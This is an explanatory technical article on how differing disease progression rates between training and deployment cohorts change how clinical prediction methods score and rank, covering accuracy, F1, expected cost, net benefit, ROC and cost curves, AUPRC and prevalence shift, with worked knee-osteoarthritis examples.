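# Evaluating clinical AI on deployment cohorts: how different progression rates change which method ranks first

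## Training, held-out and deployment cohorts, and how methods are scored

Clinical prediction methods estimate the chance that a patient has a disease or that a disease will get worse. They include regressions on a few measurements and neural networks that take X-rays or MRI scans as input. Developers usually compare methods on patients from the same source as the training data. Hospitals then use the top-ranked method on a different population, in which the disease may progress more or less often. That difference can change every method's score without changing the ranking, or it can change which method ranks first.

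Suppose a hospital compares two methods for predicting whether knee osteoarthritis, a degenerative joint disease, will worsen within three years. Of its 1,000 patients, 270 (27%) get worse. Method A classifies 727 of the 1,000 correctly and Method B 792. A specialist clinic, which reports that 47% of its patients get worse, wants to adopt one of the two methods. Before relying on the hospital's comparison, which favours B, the clinic needs to know why more of its own patients get worse and which errors it most wants to avoid.

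### Scoring a method on one cohort

Each method gives every patient a predicted risk between 0 and 1, and flags those whose risk is above a decision threshold, which the hospital has set at 25%. Anyone who flags at 25% accepts up to three false alarms for each progressor caught, and so treats a missed progressor as three times as bad as a false alarm. In general, using a threshold t means treating a missed progressor as (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that the threshold should be chosen for medical reasons, not to get the best value of a statistic. Its example is ADNEX, a model that predicts the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common threshold for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant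 tumour treated, and clinicians from different countries have considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable.

A confusion matrix counts patients by what the method predicted and what then happened to them. The first four rows below are these counts, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Progressors flagged (true positives, TP) | 216 | 135 |
| Progressors missed (false negatives, FN) | 54 | 135 |
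| Non-progressors flagged (false positives, FP) | 219 | 73 |
| Non-progressors left unflagged (true negatives, TN) | 511 | 657 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Specificity | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 72.7% | 79.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 65% |
| F1 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Expected cost per patient (miss = 3, false alarm = 1) | 0.38 | 0.48 |

Sensitivity is the share of progressors whom the method flags, 216 of 270 for A. Specificity is the share of non-progressors whom it does not flag, 511 of 730 for A. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who progress, 216 of 435 for A. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one group, while PPV depends on both. Patients who are flagged can use PPV to judge how seriously to take the flag.

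B came out ahead in the hospital's comparison on accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly. Accuracy gives missed progressors and false alarms equal weight, and it is easy to inflate when one class is larger than the other. For example, a method that flagged nobody would have an accuracy of 73.0% here, higher than A's.

F1 is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, or 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), and it ranks Method A first. It ignores true negatives. Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues review, F1 is the only one that fails both of their tests, because an incorrect model can score higher than the correct one, and because F1 mixes statistical performance with usefulness without properly weighing the costs of errors. Expected cost does weigh them, and if a miss counts 3 and a false alarm counts 1, it comes to (3 × 54 + 219)/1,000, or 0.38 per patient, for Method A and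 0.48 for Method B. Method A is therefore the better choice for the hospital's own patients, judged by the hospital's own threshold, even though it is less accurate.

Two further measures use the predicted risks directly and need no threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random progressor has a higher predicted risk than a random non-progressor. The hospital's cohort contains 270 × 730 = 197,100 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.80 would mean that a method ranks 157,680 of them correctly. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5. Some researchers call AUROC misleading when one class is rare, because it can be high while PPV is low. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, because AUROC measures ranking and was never meant to measure the consequences of misclassification. They acknowledge, however, that no AUROC value shows that a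 method is useful.

A method is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% progress. A method can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Among 894 women with ovarian tumours, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but 23% more tumours were malignant than its predicted risks implied. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the AUROC, but it would put every woman below the 10% threshold.

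A clinical decision agent chooses a sequence of actions for a patient, such as ordering a test, waiting, referring or treating. Its score depends on the whole sequence. For example, the agent in Wu and Rus's *Safe to Stop?* (2026) requests tests until it either diagnoses or defers. They score it on the error rate among the cases it decides, the share of cases it decides, and the cost of tests and deferrals.

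### Three evaluations

A method's training cohort is the group of patients whose data were used to build it, and the simplest evaluation scores the method on those same patients. This inflates the score, because a flexible method fits chance patterns in its training data along with the real ones. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, measured the effect using data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. They drew samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients, 500 at each size, and fitted a regression to each sample to predict death within 28 days from four clinical predictors and ten noise variables. With all the data, the AUROC was 0.815. In small samples, the AUROC on the training patients ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was usually too high. In very large samples, the inflation was negligible.

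A held-out split consists of patients from the same source whom the developers set aside for testing. Results on these patients are more useful than results on the training data because they estimate how the method will do on further patients of the same kind. Collins and colleagues object to calling such a split independent, since both parts come from one dataset. They also advise against single random splits unless the dataset is very large. A split leaves less data for both building and testing the method, and developers can repeat it until they get a result they like. Collins and colleagues prefer resampling methods such as cross-validation, in which every patient takes a turn in the test set.

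A random split can hide a model's reliance on details specific to one hospital. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a hip-fracture study in which a neural network that read hip radiographs had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random held-out split. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when that study's researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52, close to guessing, when they also matched on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. Much of the original score apparently came from signs in the data of how the hospital had handled the patient. A split within the same data preserves those signs, but another hospital may not share them.

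The deployment cohort is the group of patients from the setting where the method will be used, or a separate test cohort standing in for them. Testing a finished model on this cohort is called external validation, and it shows whether performance carries over to that place and time. A good result does not establish that the model will perform well elsewhere, and Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe a single external validation as a snapshot.

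Some test designs fall between a random split and an independent cohort. *End-To-End Prediction of Knee Osteoarthritis Progression With Multi-Modal Transformers* (Panfilov, Saarakkala and colleagues, 2023) kept all patients from one site of the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a large American knee study, for testing. This is harder than a random split, but all OAI sites follow the same imaging protocol and quality control, and *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (Gillani, von Eisenhart-Rothe and colleagues, 2026) does not count such tests as independent. Only nine of the 33 studies in that review tested a model on patients from outside the source of its training data. The median AUROC was 0.81 across 40 internal results and 0.75 across 10 external ones. The difference is only a rough guide to the loss in performance, because the two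 sets of models only partly overlap.

A ranking of methods applies only to conditions like those in which the methods were evaluated. The hospital that ranked B above A on a held-out split has learned that B is more accurate for its own future patients, provided that the mix of patients and their care don't change.

### Why progression rates differ

A progression rate is the share of a cohort whose disease worsens, by a stated definition, within a stated follow-up time. Two cohorts can have different progression rates for reasons that have little to do with the biology of the disease.

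Progression rates can differ between cohorts because of how patients are recruited. The Multicenter Osteoarthritis Study (MOST) enrolled people aged 50 to 79 who already had knee osteoarthritis on X-ray or were at high risk of it, as *Deep Learning for Predicting Progression of Patellofemoral Osteoarthritis* (2023) describes. A family doctor's patients with sore knees would be a different group. Referral similarly affects how common a diagnosis is. In an ovarian tumour study across 17 centres, 26% of patients at oncology centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. The stage at which patients enter can raise or lower the progression rate, since advanced disease may worsen faster or may already be at the top of the scale in use. Tiulpin, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Multimodal Machine Learning-based Knee Osteoarthritis Progression Prediction from Plain Radiographs*, included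 only knees below the top grade of the standard X-ray scale.

Researchers sometimes set the progression rate themselves by using a case-control sample, in which they choose how many patients to include who worsened and how many who did not. *OA-MAP* (2026) used such a sample of knees, about half of them progressors. The class balance of this kind of dataset, its proportion of positive to negative cases, reflects the study design rather than how common worsening is. Class balance can vary widely between datasets for the same task. The three sets of breast masses in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* held 27 malignant cases out of 103, 36 out of 78, and 447 out of 449.

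Using a prediction method can lower the progression rate. If doctors treat the patients it flags and the treatment works, fewer of those patients get worse, and the method appears to have overestimated their risk.

Dropout can raise a cohort's progression rate in a less obvious way. Tiulpin and colleagues excluded people who left before the last visit without having progressed, which is reasonable because nobody knows what happened to their knees afterwards, but kept people who progressed and then left. Suppose that 1,000 people enter, 270 progress, and 200 of the other 730 leave early. Excluding those 200 raises the progression rate from 27% to 34% (270 out of 800).

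Studies also define progression differently. Gillani and colleagues found nine definitions of knee progression in 33 studies, including a rise in X-ray grade, a loss of at least 0.7 mm of joint space, a rise of nine points on a pain questionnaire, and knee replacement surgery. Whether a patient has surgery depends on insurance and access to care as well as on the knee.

Length of follow-up alone can account for a large gap. If every patient who has not yet progressed has a 10% chance of doing so in the coming year, a fraction 0.9^t is still free of progression after t years, and the progression rate is 1 − 0.9^t. Three years of follow-up gives 1 − 0.729, or 27%. Six years gives 1 − 0.531, or 47%. The disease is equally aggressive in both cases. (The same two percentages happen to be the shares of progressors in the OAI and MOST knees of Tiulpin and colleagues, where follow-up was of similar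 length and so cannot be the explanation.)

Real progression rates rise unevenly. Among the OAI knees studied by Panfilov and colleagues, 5.7% had progressed after one year, 8.4% after two, 11.9% after three, 14.5% after four and 27.7% after eight. A constant 5.7% a year would have produced 37% by year eight. The samples also shrank, from 3,967 people at one year to 2,421 at eight. Researchers cannot always match follow-up times across cohorts. *Prediction of knee osteoarthritis progression using radiological descriptors* used 48 months of follow-up in OAI and 60 in MOST because neither study had images at the other's time point.

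### What kind of shift lies behind a changed rate

These causes do not all affect a method in the same way. Here, x denotes a patient's findings, such as age, symptoms and scans, and y denotes the outcome.

In a prevalence shift, often called label shift, the share of positive cases P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. The proportion of progressors rises or falls, but progressors and non-progressors each look as they did before. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, gives the example of detecting stroke on brain scans in an ordinary hospital and then in a stroke centre that receives patients with stroke symptoms. A larger share of the stroke centre's patients have had a stroke, but a given stroke should look the same on a scan in both places.

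In a case-mix shift, P(x | y) changes: the patients within each class are different, for example in severity or stage. A model built on hospital admissions and then used in general practice meets this problem, as Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, point out, because patients in general practice tend to be earlier in the course of the disease. (Van Amsterdam uses "case-mix" more broadly, for any change in how common the causes are, which takes in prevalence shift as well.)

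The third possibility is a change in the relation between findings and outcome, so that patients with the same findings now fare differently. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a study of cancer recurrence, lists differing standards of care between centres among the causes. Such a change also occurred in heart surgery, where EuroSCORE is used to predict the risk of death in hospital. In a British and Irish series that ran from 2001 to 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. A prevalence shift also changes the risk that goes with given findings, by Bayes' rule, but it cannot explain these numbers. If deaths had become rarer and nothing else had changed, the average patient would have looked healthier and the average prediction would have fallen. Instead,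 surgeons were operating on patients who looked sicker, and a larger share of them survived.

Real cohorts usually differ in several ways at once, and Butler and colleagues think such joint shifts occur more often than not in healthcare. Differences in scanners and laboratory methods also alter x, even when the patients are the same.

Prevalence shift is nevertheless the easiest case to reason about, and it is a plausible model when the disease causes the findings. A melanoma determines how the skin lesion looks, so a clinic with twice as many melanomas sees more of these lesions, but each looks much as it would elsewhere. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest finding the direction of causation by asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing the image would change a radiologist's outline of a tumour, so there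 the image causes the label, but it would not change a biopsy result. Van Amsterdam proves that when the disease causes the findings and only its frequency changes, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same, because they depend only on how findings are distributed within each class. Calibration does change with prevalence. Even here the model is an idealisation, and reviews of diagnostic tests do find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence.

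In predicting progression, the causal direction is often reversed. Age, weight and an old injury help cause the worsening, so a new setting changes how common each set of findings is but may not change the risk that goes with it. According to van Amsterdam, a perfectly calibrated method then stays calibrated while its AUROC changes. A registry of cardiovascular models gave some support for this. Across 1,170 external validations of 342 models, the relative change in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of those validations were of diagnostic models, and the registry had no calibration figures, so the claim about calibration went untested. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, add a qualification from their work on classifiers for online comments. Two kinds of case can receive the same score but have different true risks,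 so the score's calibration changes if the mix of the two changes.

Evaluators therefore need to find out why a cohort's progression rate is higher. Case-control sampling that selects on the outcome alone produces a prevalence shift by construction, changing the proportion of progressors but not the kinds of patients within each class. Recruiting sicker patients usually changes the patients within each class too. Longer follow-up resembles case-control sampling, but its effect is closer to that of recruiting sicker patients. People who worsen in years four to six count as non-progressors at three years and as progressors at six, and they are probably the slower cases, with fainter signs at the start.

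## Theory: how a changed progression rate reverses a ranking

When two cohorts differ only by a prevalence shift, a method that keeps its decision threshold has the same sensitivity and specificity in both. Its accuracy still changes, and the size of the change differs between methods. The ranking by accuracy can therefore reverse even though no method has become better or worse at recognising patients who progress or those who do not.

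### Accuracy at a new progression rate

Let π stand for the progression rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Accuracy is the average of Se and Sp, weighted by the share of patients in each class:

accuracy = π × Se + (1 − π) × Sp

As a function of π this is a straight line, which starts at Sp when nobody progresses and ends at Se when everybody does. Two different straight lines meet at most once. Setting the accuracies of Methods 1 and 2 equal and solving for π gives the crossing rate:

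π* = (Sp₁ − Sp₂) / [(Sp₁ − Sp₂) + (Se₂ − Se₁)]

The result lies between 0 and 1 only if one method has higher specificity and the other has higher sensitivity. A method that is better on both is more accurate at every progression rate.

In another example, Method C has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, and Method D has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80. Their accuracies are equal when the progression rate is 0.15/(0.15 + 0.25), or 37.5%. In a hospital where 27% of patients progress, C is more accurate (0.856 versus 0.814). In a clinic where 47% progress, D is more accurate (0.824 versus 0.786). The ranking reverses because C is better than D only at classifying patients who don't progress, and they make up a smaller share of the clinic's patients.

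Predicting "stable" for every patient has an accuracy of 1 − π, which is 0.73 at the hospital and 0.53 at the clinic. Both methods beat this baseline at both sites, but D beats it by only 8 percentage points at the hospital. D is less accurate than the baseline when the progression rate is below 19%, and C is less accurate when it is below 7.7%.

The accuracies of methods A and B from the opening example also cross, at a progression rate of 40%. B was more accurate at the hospital, but under a pure prevalence shift A would be more accurate at the clinic, by 74.7% to 71.2%.

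Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, show a ranking reversing on real data. They trained a decision tree and a much simpler one-question rule on Japanese credit applications, and the two had equal error rates when 44.5% of cases were positive. The simple rule made fewer errors when the share of positives was higher, and the tree made fewer when it was lower. Because 44.5% of the dataset is positive, a test at that class balance would have shown a tie, even though the two methods differ at every other share. Drummond and Holte distinguish the share of positives in the training data, the test data and deployment, and only the deployment share belongs in the formula.

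The crossing rate is an estimate, often a rough one. If the figures for C and D came from 270 progressors and 730 non-progressors, and the two methods' errors were independent, a 95% interval for the crossing rate would run from about 29% to 46%. At a third hospital with a progression rate of 35%, nobody could say with confidence which method was more accurate.

### F1, expected cost and net benefit

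The same shift can reverse one measure and leave another alone. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, writes F1 in terms of the class ratio. With FPR for the false positive rate, 1 − Sp, his formula becomes:

F1 = 2 × Se / [1 + Se + FPR × (1 − π)/π]

At a progression rate of 10%, C leads D on F1 by 0.59 to 0.47, but at 27% D leads by 0.71 to 0.69. The two methods tie on F1 at 23.7%, well below the 37.5% at which they tie on accuracy. The F1 ranking reverses at a lower rate because F1 does not count true negatives, which are C's strength. The hospital's rate of 27% lies between these two points, so its staff would find C ahead on accuracy and D ahead on F1 for the same patients and predictions.

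Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, show this kind of switch in F1 and point out that a researcher who controls the test set's class balance could easily abuse it by choosing a balance at which a favoured method wins. They recommend plotting F1 against the share of positives instead of reporting it at a single share.

Expected cost also depends on π:

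expected cost = π × (1 − Se) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × FPR × cost of a false alarm

This too is a straight line in π, so two methods again cross at most once. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the odds of progression at the crossing, π*/(1 − π*), equal the odds at the accuracy crossing divided by k. For C and D, the accuracy odds are 0.6 (37.5 to 62.5). With k = 3, which corresponds to a decision threshold of 25%, the odds fall to 0.2 and the crossing rate to 16.7%. The hospital and the clinic both have progression rates above 16.7%, so D is better by this measure in both, and the reversal in accuracy doesn't affect the choice.

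A reversal between progression rates of 27% and 47% requires a k between about 0.68 and 1.62. The hospital and the clinic should therefore prefer different methods only if they regard the two errors as about equally bad, which is seldom the case in medicine. The same is true of methods A and B. With k = 3 they cross at 18.2%, and A is the better choice for both institutions.

Net benefit, which Van Calster and colleagues consider essential to report, expresses these costs in units of true positives. At a decision threshold t, it is the share of patients who are true positives, minus t/(1 − t) times the share who are false positives. At the hospital, with t = 25%, net benefit is 0.150 for C and 0.181 for D, so using D instead of C is worth about three extra true positives per 100 patients with no added false alarms. Net benefit equals π minus t/(1 − t) times the expected cost (with a false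 alarm costing 1). At any given rate and threshold, the two measures therefore rank methods identically, and their rankings reverse at the same π.

Both formulas assume one decision per patient, with two possible errors. An agent that orders several tests before acting has costs at each step, which the section on clinical decision agents covers.

### Iso-performance lines and cost curves

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) graph has the false positive rate on its horizontal axis and sensitivity on its vertical axis. A method with one threshold is a single point, so C is at (0.05, 0.60) and D is at (0.20, 0.85). Varying the threshold moves the point along a curve, and the area under that curve is the AUROC.

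The progression rate does not appear on the graph at all. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, bring it in through iso-performance lines, which join points that have equal expected cost. Their slope is

m = (1 − π) × cost of a false alarm / (π × cost of a miss)

The slope is the number of points of sensitivity a method must gain to make up for one more point of false positive rate. Going from C to D gains 25 points of sensitivity and adds 15 points of false positive rate, a ratio of 1.67. If a miss and a false positive are equally bad, the required ratio is 2.70 at the hospital and 1.13 at the clinic, so the hospital should stay with C and the clinic should use D. If a miss is three times as bad as a false positive, the hospital's required ratio falls to 0.90, and D is the better choice there too.

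Drummond and Holte found slopes hard to judge by eye, so they drew the same information as cost curves. The horizontal axis is the progression rate with the costs folded in:

x = π × cost of a miss / [π × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × cost of a false alarm]

The vertical axis is expected cost as a fraction of the cost of getting every patient wrong. Each method with a fixed threshold is a straight line from its false positive rate at x = 0 to its miss rate, 1 − Se, at x = 1. C's line rises from 0.05 to 0.40, D's falls from 0.20 to 0.15, and they cross at x = 0.375 whatever the costs are. With equal costs, x equals π, so the hospital and the clinic fall on opposite sides of the crossing. With k = 3, the hospital moves to x = 0.53 and the clinic to x = 0.73, and D has the lower expected cost at both.

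The same graph includes lines for flagging nobody and flagging everybody, so it is easy to see when a method is worse than either. C is worth using only between x = 0.08 and x = 0.70, and D only between 0.19 and 0.84. The graph can also show a confidence interval for the difference between two methods. To compute it, Drummond and Holte resample progressors and non-progressors separately and keep each patient's two predictions together. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap would be too cautious, because it amounts to assuming that the methods' errors are perfectly negatively correlated.

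Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, object that an axis combining cost and class balance is ambiguous, because the same x could mean a rare disease that is serious to miss or a common one that is less serious to miss. They fix the cost ratio, then average net benefit over a range of plausible rates with bounds set by the user, adjusting the thresholds to each rate. They spread the weight evenly over the log odds, so for a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, about half the weight falls below 1 in 1,000. The weighting matters less for methods with fixed thresholds. The expected cost of these methods is linear in π, so its average over any set of plausible rates is the cost at the average rate.

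### What re-tuning the threshold changes

So far each method has kept its threshold, as it would if the clinic installed the hospital's software unchanged. But the clinic could re-tune, either by correcting the predicted risks for its own progression rate (see the section on checks before deployment) or by choosing a new threshold on the uncorrected scores. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* that a decision rule tuned on development data does not carry over to a different prevalence.

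Re-tuning the cut-off for each cohort can make a reversal disappear. Suppose scores are normally distributed in each class with equal spread, and progressors score 1.89 standard deviations higher on average. The ROC curve then passes within half a percentage point of both C and D, so they could be the same software with two different cut-offs. With the best cut-off for each cohort, either method would have an accuracy of 0.857 at the hospital and 0.828 at the clinic. A comparison that reports only sensitivity and specificity at one threshold can't distinguish this situation from a real difference between methods.

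When both methods' thresholds are re-tuned optimally for the new progression rate, the ranking can reverse only if their ROC curves cross. If Method 1's curve is nowhere below Method 2's, then for every Method 2 threshold there is a Method 1 threshold with the same false positive rate and at least as high a sensitivity. Method 1's lowest possible cost is therefore no higher than Method 2's at any progression rate π.

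Provost and Fawcett describe two ranking methods whose ROC curves cross. The rule-in method identifies 40% of the positive cases by a sign that no negative case has, ranks them at the top and orders everyone else at random. The rule-out method identifies 40% of the negative cases, ranks them at the bottom and orders everyone else at random. Each has an AUROC of 0.70. Suppose both methods are used to predict progression, with a loss of 1 for each false alarm and 1.5 for each miss. With the best threshold for each method at each site, the average loss per patient at the hospital is 0.24 for rule-in and 0.41 for rule-out, whose best threshold there flags nobody. At the clinic, the average loss is 0.42 for rule-in and 0.32 for rule-out. The two methods have equal loss at a progression rate of 40%, and no choice of thresholds can remove the reversal.

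A clinic with limited capacity faces a similar choice. In Provost and Fawcett's version, half of 100 cases are positive, and staff can handle only the highest-ranked ones. The rule-in method is better if staff can handle fewer than 50 cases, and the rule-out method is better if they can handle more.

Two methods' curves must cross for their ranking to reverse, but crossing doesn't guarantee a reversal. One curve may rise above the other only where the other has a dent, and a mixture of two thresholds on the dented curve can do better there than the first method. Provost and Fawcett therefore compare methods on the convex hull, the outer boundary of all the curves together. A method that contributes no point to the hull is never the unique best choice at any rate or cost. The rate at which the ranking reverses comes from the slope of the straight line that touches both curves, not from the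 point where they cross.

Crossings seem to be common. Provost and Fawcett cite a study by Andrew Bradley of six medical datasets and six learning algorithms, in which no algorithm had the highest curve throughout on any dataset. In their own work with Ron Kohavi, a single algorithm dominated on only one of ten datasets. On a credit-approval dataset, with equal costs, naive Bayes was best at rates below about 33% and a set of combined decision trees was best from there to 94%, so a move from 27% to 47% would have changed the choice even after re-tuning. But complete dominance is a demanding standard, and some of the curves were very close. On a satellite-image dataset, two nearly identical nearest-neighbour methods each had the higher curve over some ranges, which looks more like noise than a difference worth acting on.

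### Measures whose order stays fixed

A pure prevalence shift cannot change how some measures rank methods. The table compares C and D at fixed thresholds and lists C's score first.

| Measure | 10% progress | 27% progress | 47% progress | Order reverses at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.915 / 0.805 | 0.856 / 0.814 | 0.786 / 0.824 | 37.5% |
| F1 | 0.585 / 0.466 | 0.692 / 0.711 | 0.724 / 0.819 | 23.7% |
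| Expected cost (miss = 3) | 0.165 / 0.225 | 0.361 / 0.268 | 0.591 / 0.318 | 16.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.775 / 0.825 | 0.775 / 0.825 | 0.775 / 0.825 | never |
| PPV | 0.571 / 0.321 | 0.816 / 0.611 | 0.914 / 0.790 | never |

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, so it does not depend on π. It equals the accuracy a method would have in a cohort where exactly half the patients progress. Ranking by balanced accuracy amounts to treating a miss as (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm, which is 2.7 times at the hospital and 1.1 times at the clinic. The ranking stays the same because this ratio changes with π, and there is no medical reason why it should.

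The progression rate π changes each method's PPV but not the ranking of methods by PPV. PPV equals 1/[1 + (FPR/Se) × (1 − π)/π], so the method with the lower ratio of false positive rate to sensitivity has the higher PPV at every rate. Comparing PPV between methods with different sensitivities is not very informative, though, because flagging only the most obvious cases can raise a method's PPV. The comparison is more useful at a fixed sensitivity. If both methods catch 80% of progressors, the one with the lower false positive rate has the higher PPV in any cohort.

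AUROC, like balanced accuracy, stays the same when only the progression rate changes. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) confirmed this by simulation in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They tested three classifiers of different quality on sets of 10,000 cases in which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive, repeating each test 1,000 times. Each classifier's median AUROC did not change across these rates, and neither did their ranking.

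A stable ranking may still be wrong for a given clinic. The rule-in and rule-out methods have equal AUROCs at every progression rate, yet their costs differ greatly. Flores and colleagues show that the AUROC of a calibrated model can be read as its average accuracy over many class balances, with weights that depend on the model's scores. The AUROCs of two models tested on the same patients therefore average accuracy over different mixtures of class balances, and neither mixture necessarily resembles the clinic's.

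### The dispute over precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) as the threshold varies. The area under it (AUPRC) summarises a method in one number, as AUROC does. Changing π does not change which method has the higher PPV at a given sensitivity, so if one method's curve is above the other's throughout, that method has the higher AUPRC at every π. If the curves cross, each method leads over part of the range, and a change in π alters the size of those leads unequally, so the ranking by AUPRC can reverse.

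If the rule-in method is weakened so that it recognises only 10% of progressors, and the rule-out method is left unchanged, their AUROCs are 0.55 and 0.70 in every cohort. The rule-in method has the higher AUPRC when 10% of patients progress (0.22 against 0.16) and at the hospital's 27% (0.39 against 0.38). The rule-out method has the higher AUPRC at the clinic's 47% (0.60 against 0.58). The ranking reverses at a progression rate of about 32%. Brabec and colleagues show two classifiers whose AUPRC ranking also reverses between a prevalence of 10% and one of 0.1%.

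Many researchers nevertheless prefer AUPRC when positive cases are rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying imbalanced data, gives the usual reason, which is that abundant negatives can dominate AUROC, so a large improvement on the rare class barely changes it. Brabec and colleagues share that view even though they document how AUPRC depends on prevalence. A threshold that flags half of all healthy people is useless in practice for a rare disease, but AUROC counts that part of the ROC curve like any other.

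McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general claim. They first express both measures using the false positive rates found by setting the threshold at each progressor's score in turn. AUROC is 1 minus the average of these rates. For AUPRC, each rate is divided by the share of all patients flagged at that threshold, and AUPRC is 1 minus (1 − π) times the average of the results. The division gives more weight to false alarms near the top of the list, where a method flags few patients. The share flagged depends on π, so the weights change from cohort to cohort.

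McDermott and colleagues then consider what happens when a method improves by correcting one mistake, a progressor ranked just below a non-progressor. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the mistake is, which is 1/197,100 in the hospital's cohort, with its 197,100 pairs. AUPRC rises more if the mistake is near the top. The choice between the two metrics should therefore depend on which mistakes matter, and class imbalance doesn't determine that. They recommend AUROC for comparisons with no particular use in mind, and for screening, where the serious errors are sick patients with low scores. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are the serious errors and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing molecules for laboratory tests.

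This raises a fairness concern because patients from the group with the higher rate tend to be at the top of the list. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly chose the change that most improved AUPRC. The higher-rate group gained most, and in one version the lower-rate group's AUROC fell. Choosing changes by AUROC instead improved both groups. The evidence from four real datasets was weaker, and results were mixed where the groups' rates were similar. A cohort that pools early-stage and late-stage patients could have the same problem.

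They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that AUPRC is better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. That shows poor scholarship but doesn't prove the claim wrong, and the argument against the claim is mathematical.

Richardson and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to some readers' mistaken belief that the ROC curve hides a poor PPV. Anyone who knows π can calculate PPV from a point on the curve. In one of their simulations, the same point had a PPV of 0.87 when 10% of cases were positive and 0.39 when 1% were. For people who care mainly about the highest-ranked cases, Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring the area under the curve only up to a false positive rate of 10%, which is still independent of π. Van Calster and colleagues reject this partial area too, because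 the lowest acceptable specificity itself depends on prevalence and sensitivity.

*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) offers another fix, which is to recalculate precision, F1 and AUPRC at a fixed reference class ratio. This makes scores from different cohorts comparable, but it ranks methods as they would rank at the reference ratio, and a different ratio may put a different method first. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise in small samples with few positives. Some clinical papers now report both areas. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, for example, uses AUROC to measure how well a model ranks patients and AUPRC to measure how many true cases are among its top predictions. Reporting both is a reasonable way to describe a model, but when the progression rate and costs are known, one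 can choose a method directly by expected cost or net benefit, without either area.

### When the AUROC order itself changes

If C beats D on accuracy, F1, expected cost or AUPRC at one site and loses at another, a different progression rate may be the whole explanation. But if two finished models change places on AUROC, and the change is too large to be chance, something other than the progression rate differs between the cohorts. The progressors may be at an earlier stage, which can lower sensitivity (discussed in the section on validation in new populations), or the clinic may use a different scanner or define progression differently.

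Chance could well explain a reversal in ranking. With 270 progressors and 730 non-progressors, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.017, so methods whose AUROCs differ by 0.01 can easily swap ranks between two samples from the same population.

But an unchanged AUROC order does not show that only the rate has changed, because both methods may have become worse. A better test is to predict the new scores from the old ones. Williams did this with simulated data, using a test set of 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives to predict the precision-recall curve for a set with 500 positives and 5,000 negatives. The predicted and actual curves agreed closely. For Method D at the clinic, the formula predicts an accuracy of 82.4%. If a large sample there gives 76% with the threshold unchanged, then D's sensitivity or specificity differs from its value at the hospital.

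## Controlled experiments that change only the class balance

Real cohorts seldom differ only in prevalence, but researchers can create test sets that do. They train a method once, then draw several test sets from one pool of labelled patients, varying the proportion of positive cases. The method and the pool stay fixed, so any systematic change in a score comes from the class balance.

### How resampling works

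The hospital's 270 progressors and 730 non-progressors can serve as the pool. An evaluator can imitate the clinic, where 47% progress, by keeping all 270 progressors and drawing 304 non-progressors at random. To imitate a population where 10% progress, the evaluator keeps all 730 non-progressors and draws 81 progressors. Repeating each draw many times and averaging the scores reduces the effect of which patients happen to be drawn.

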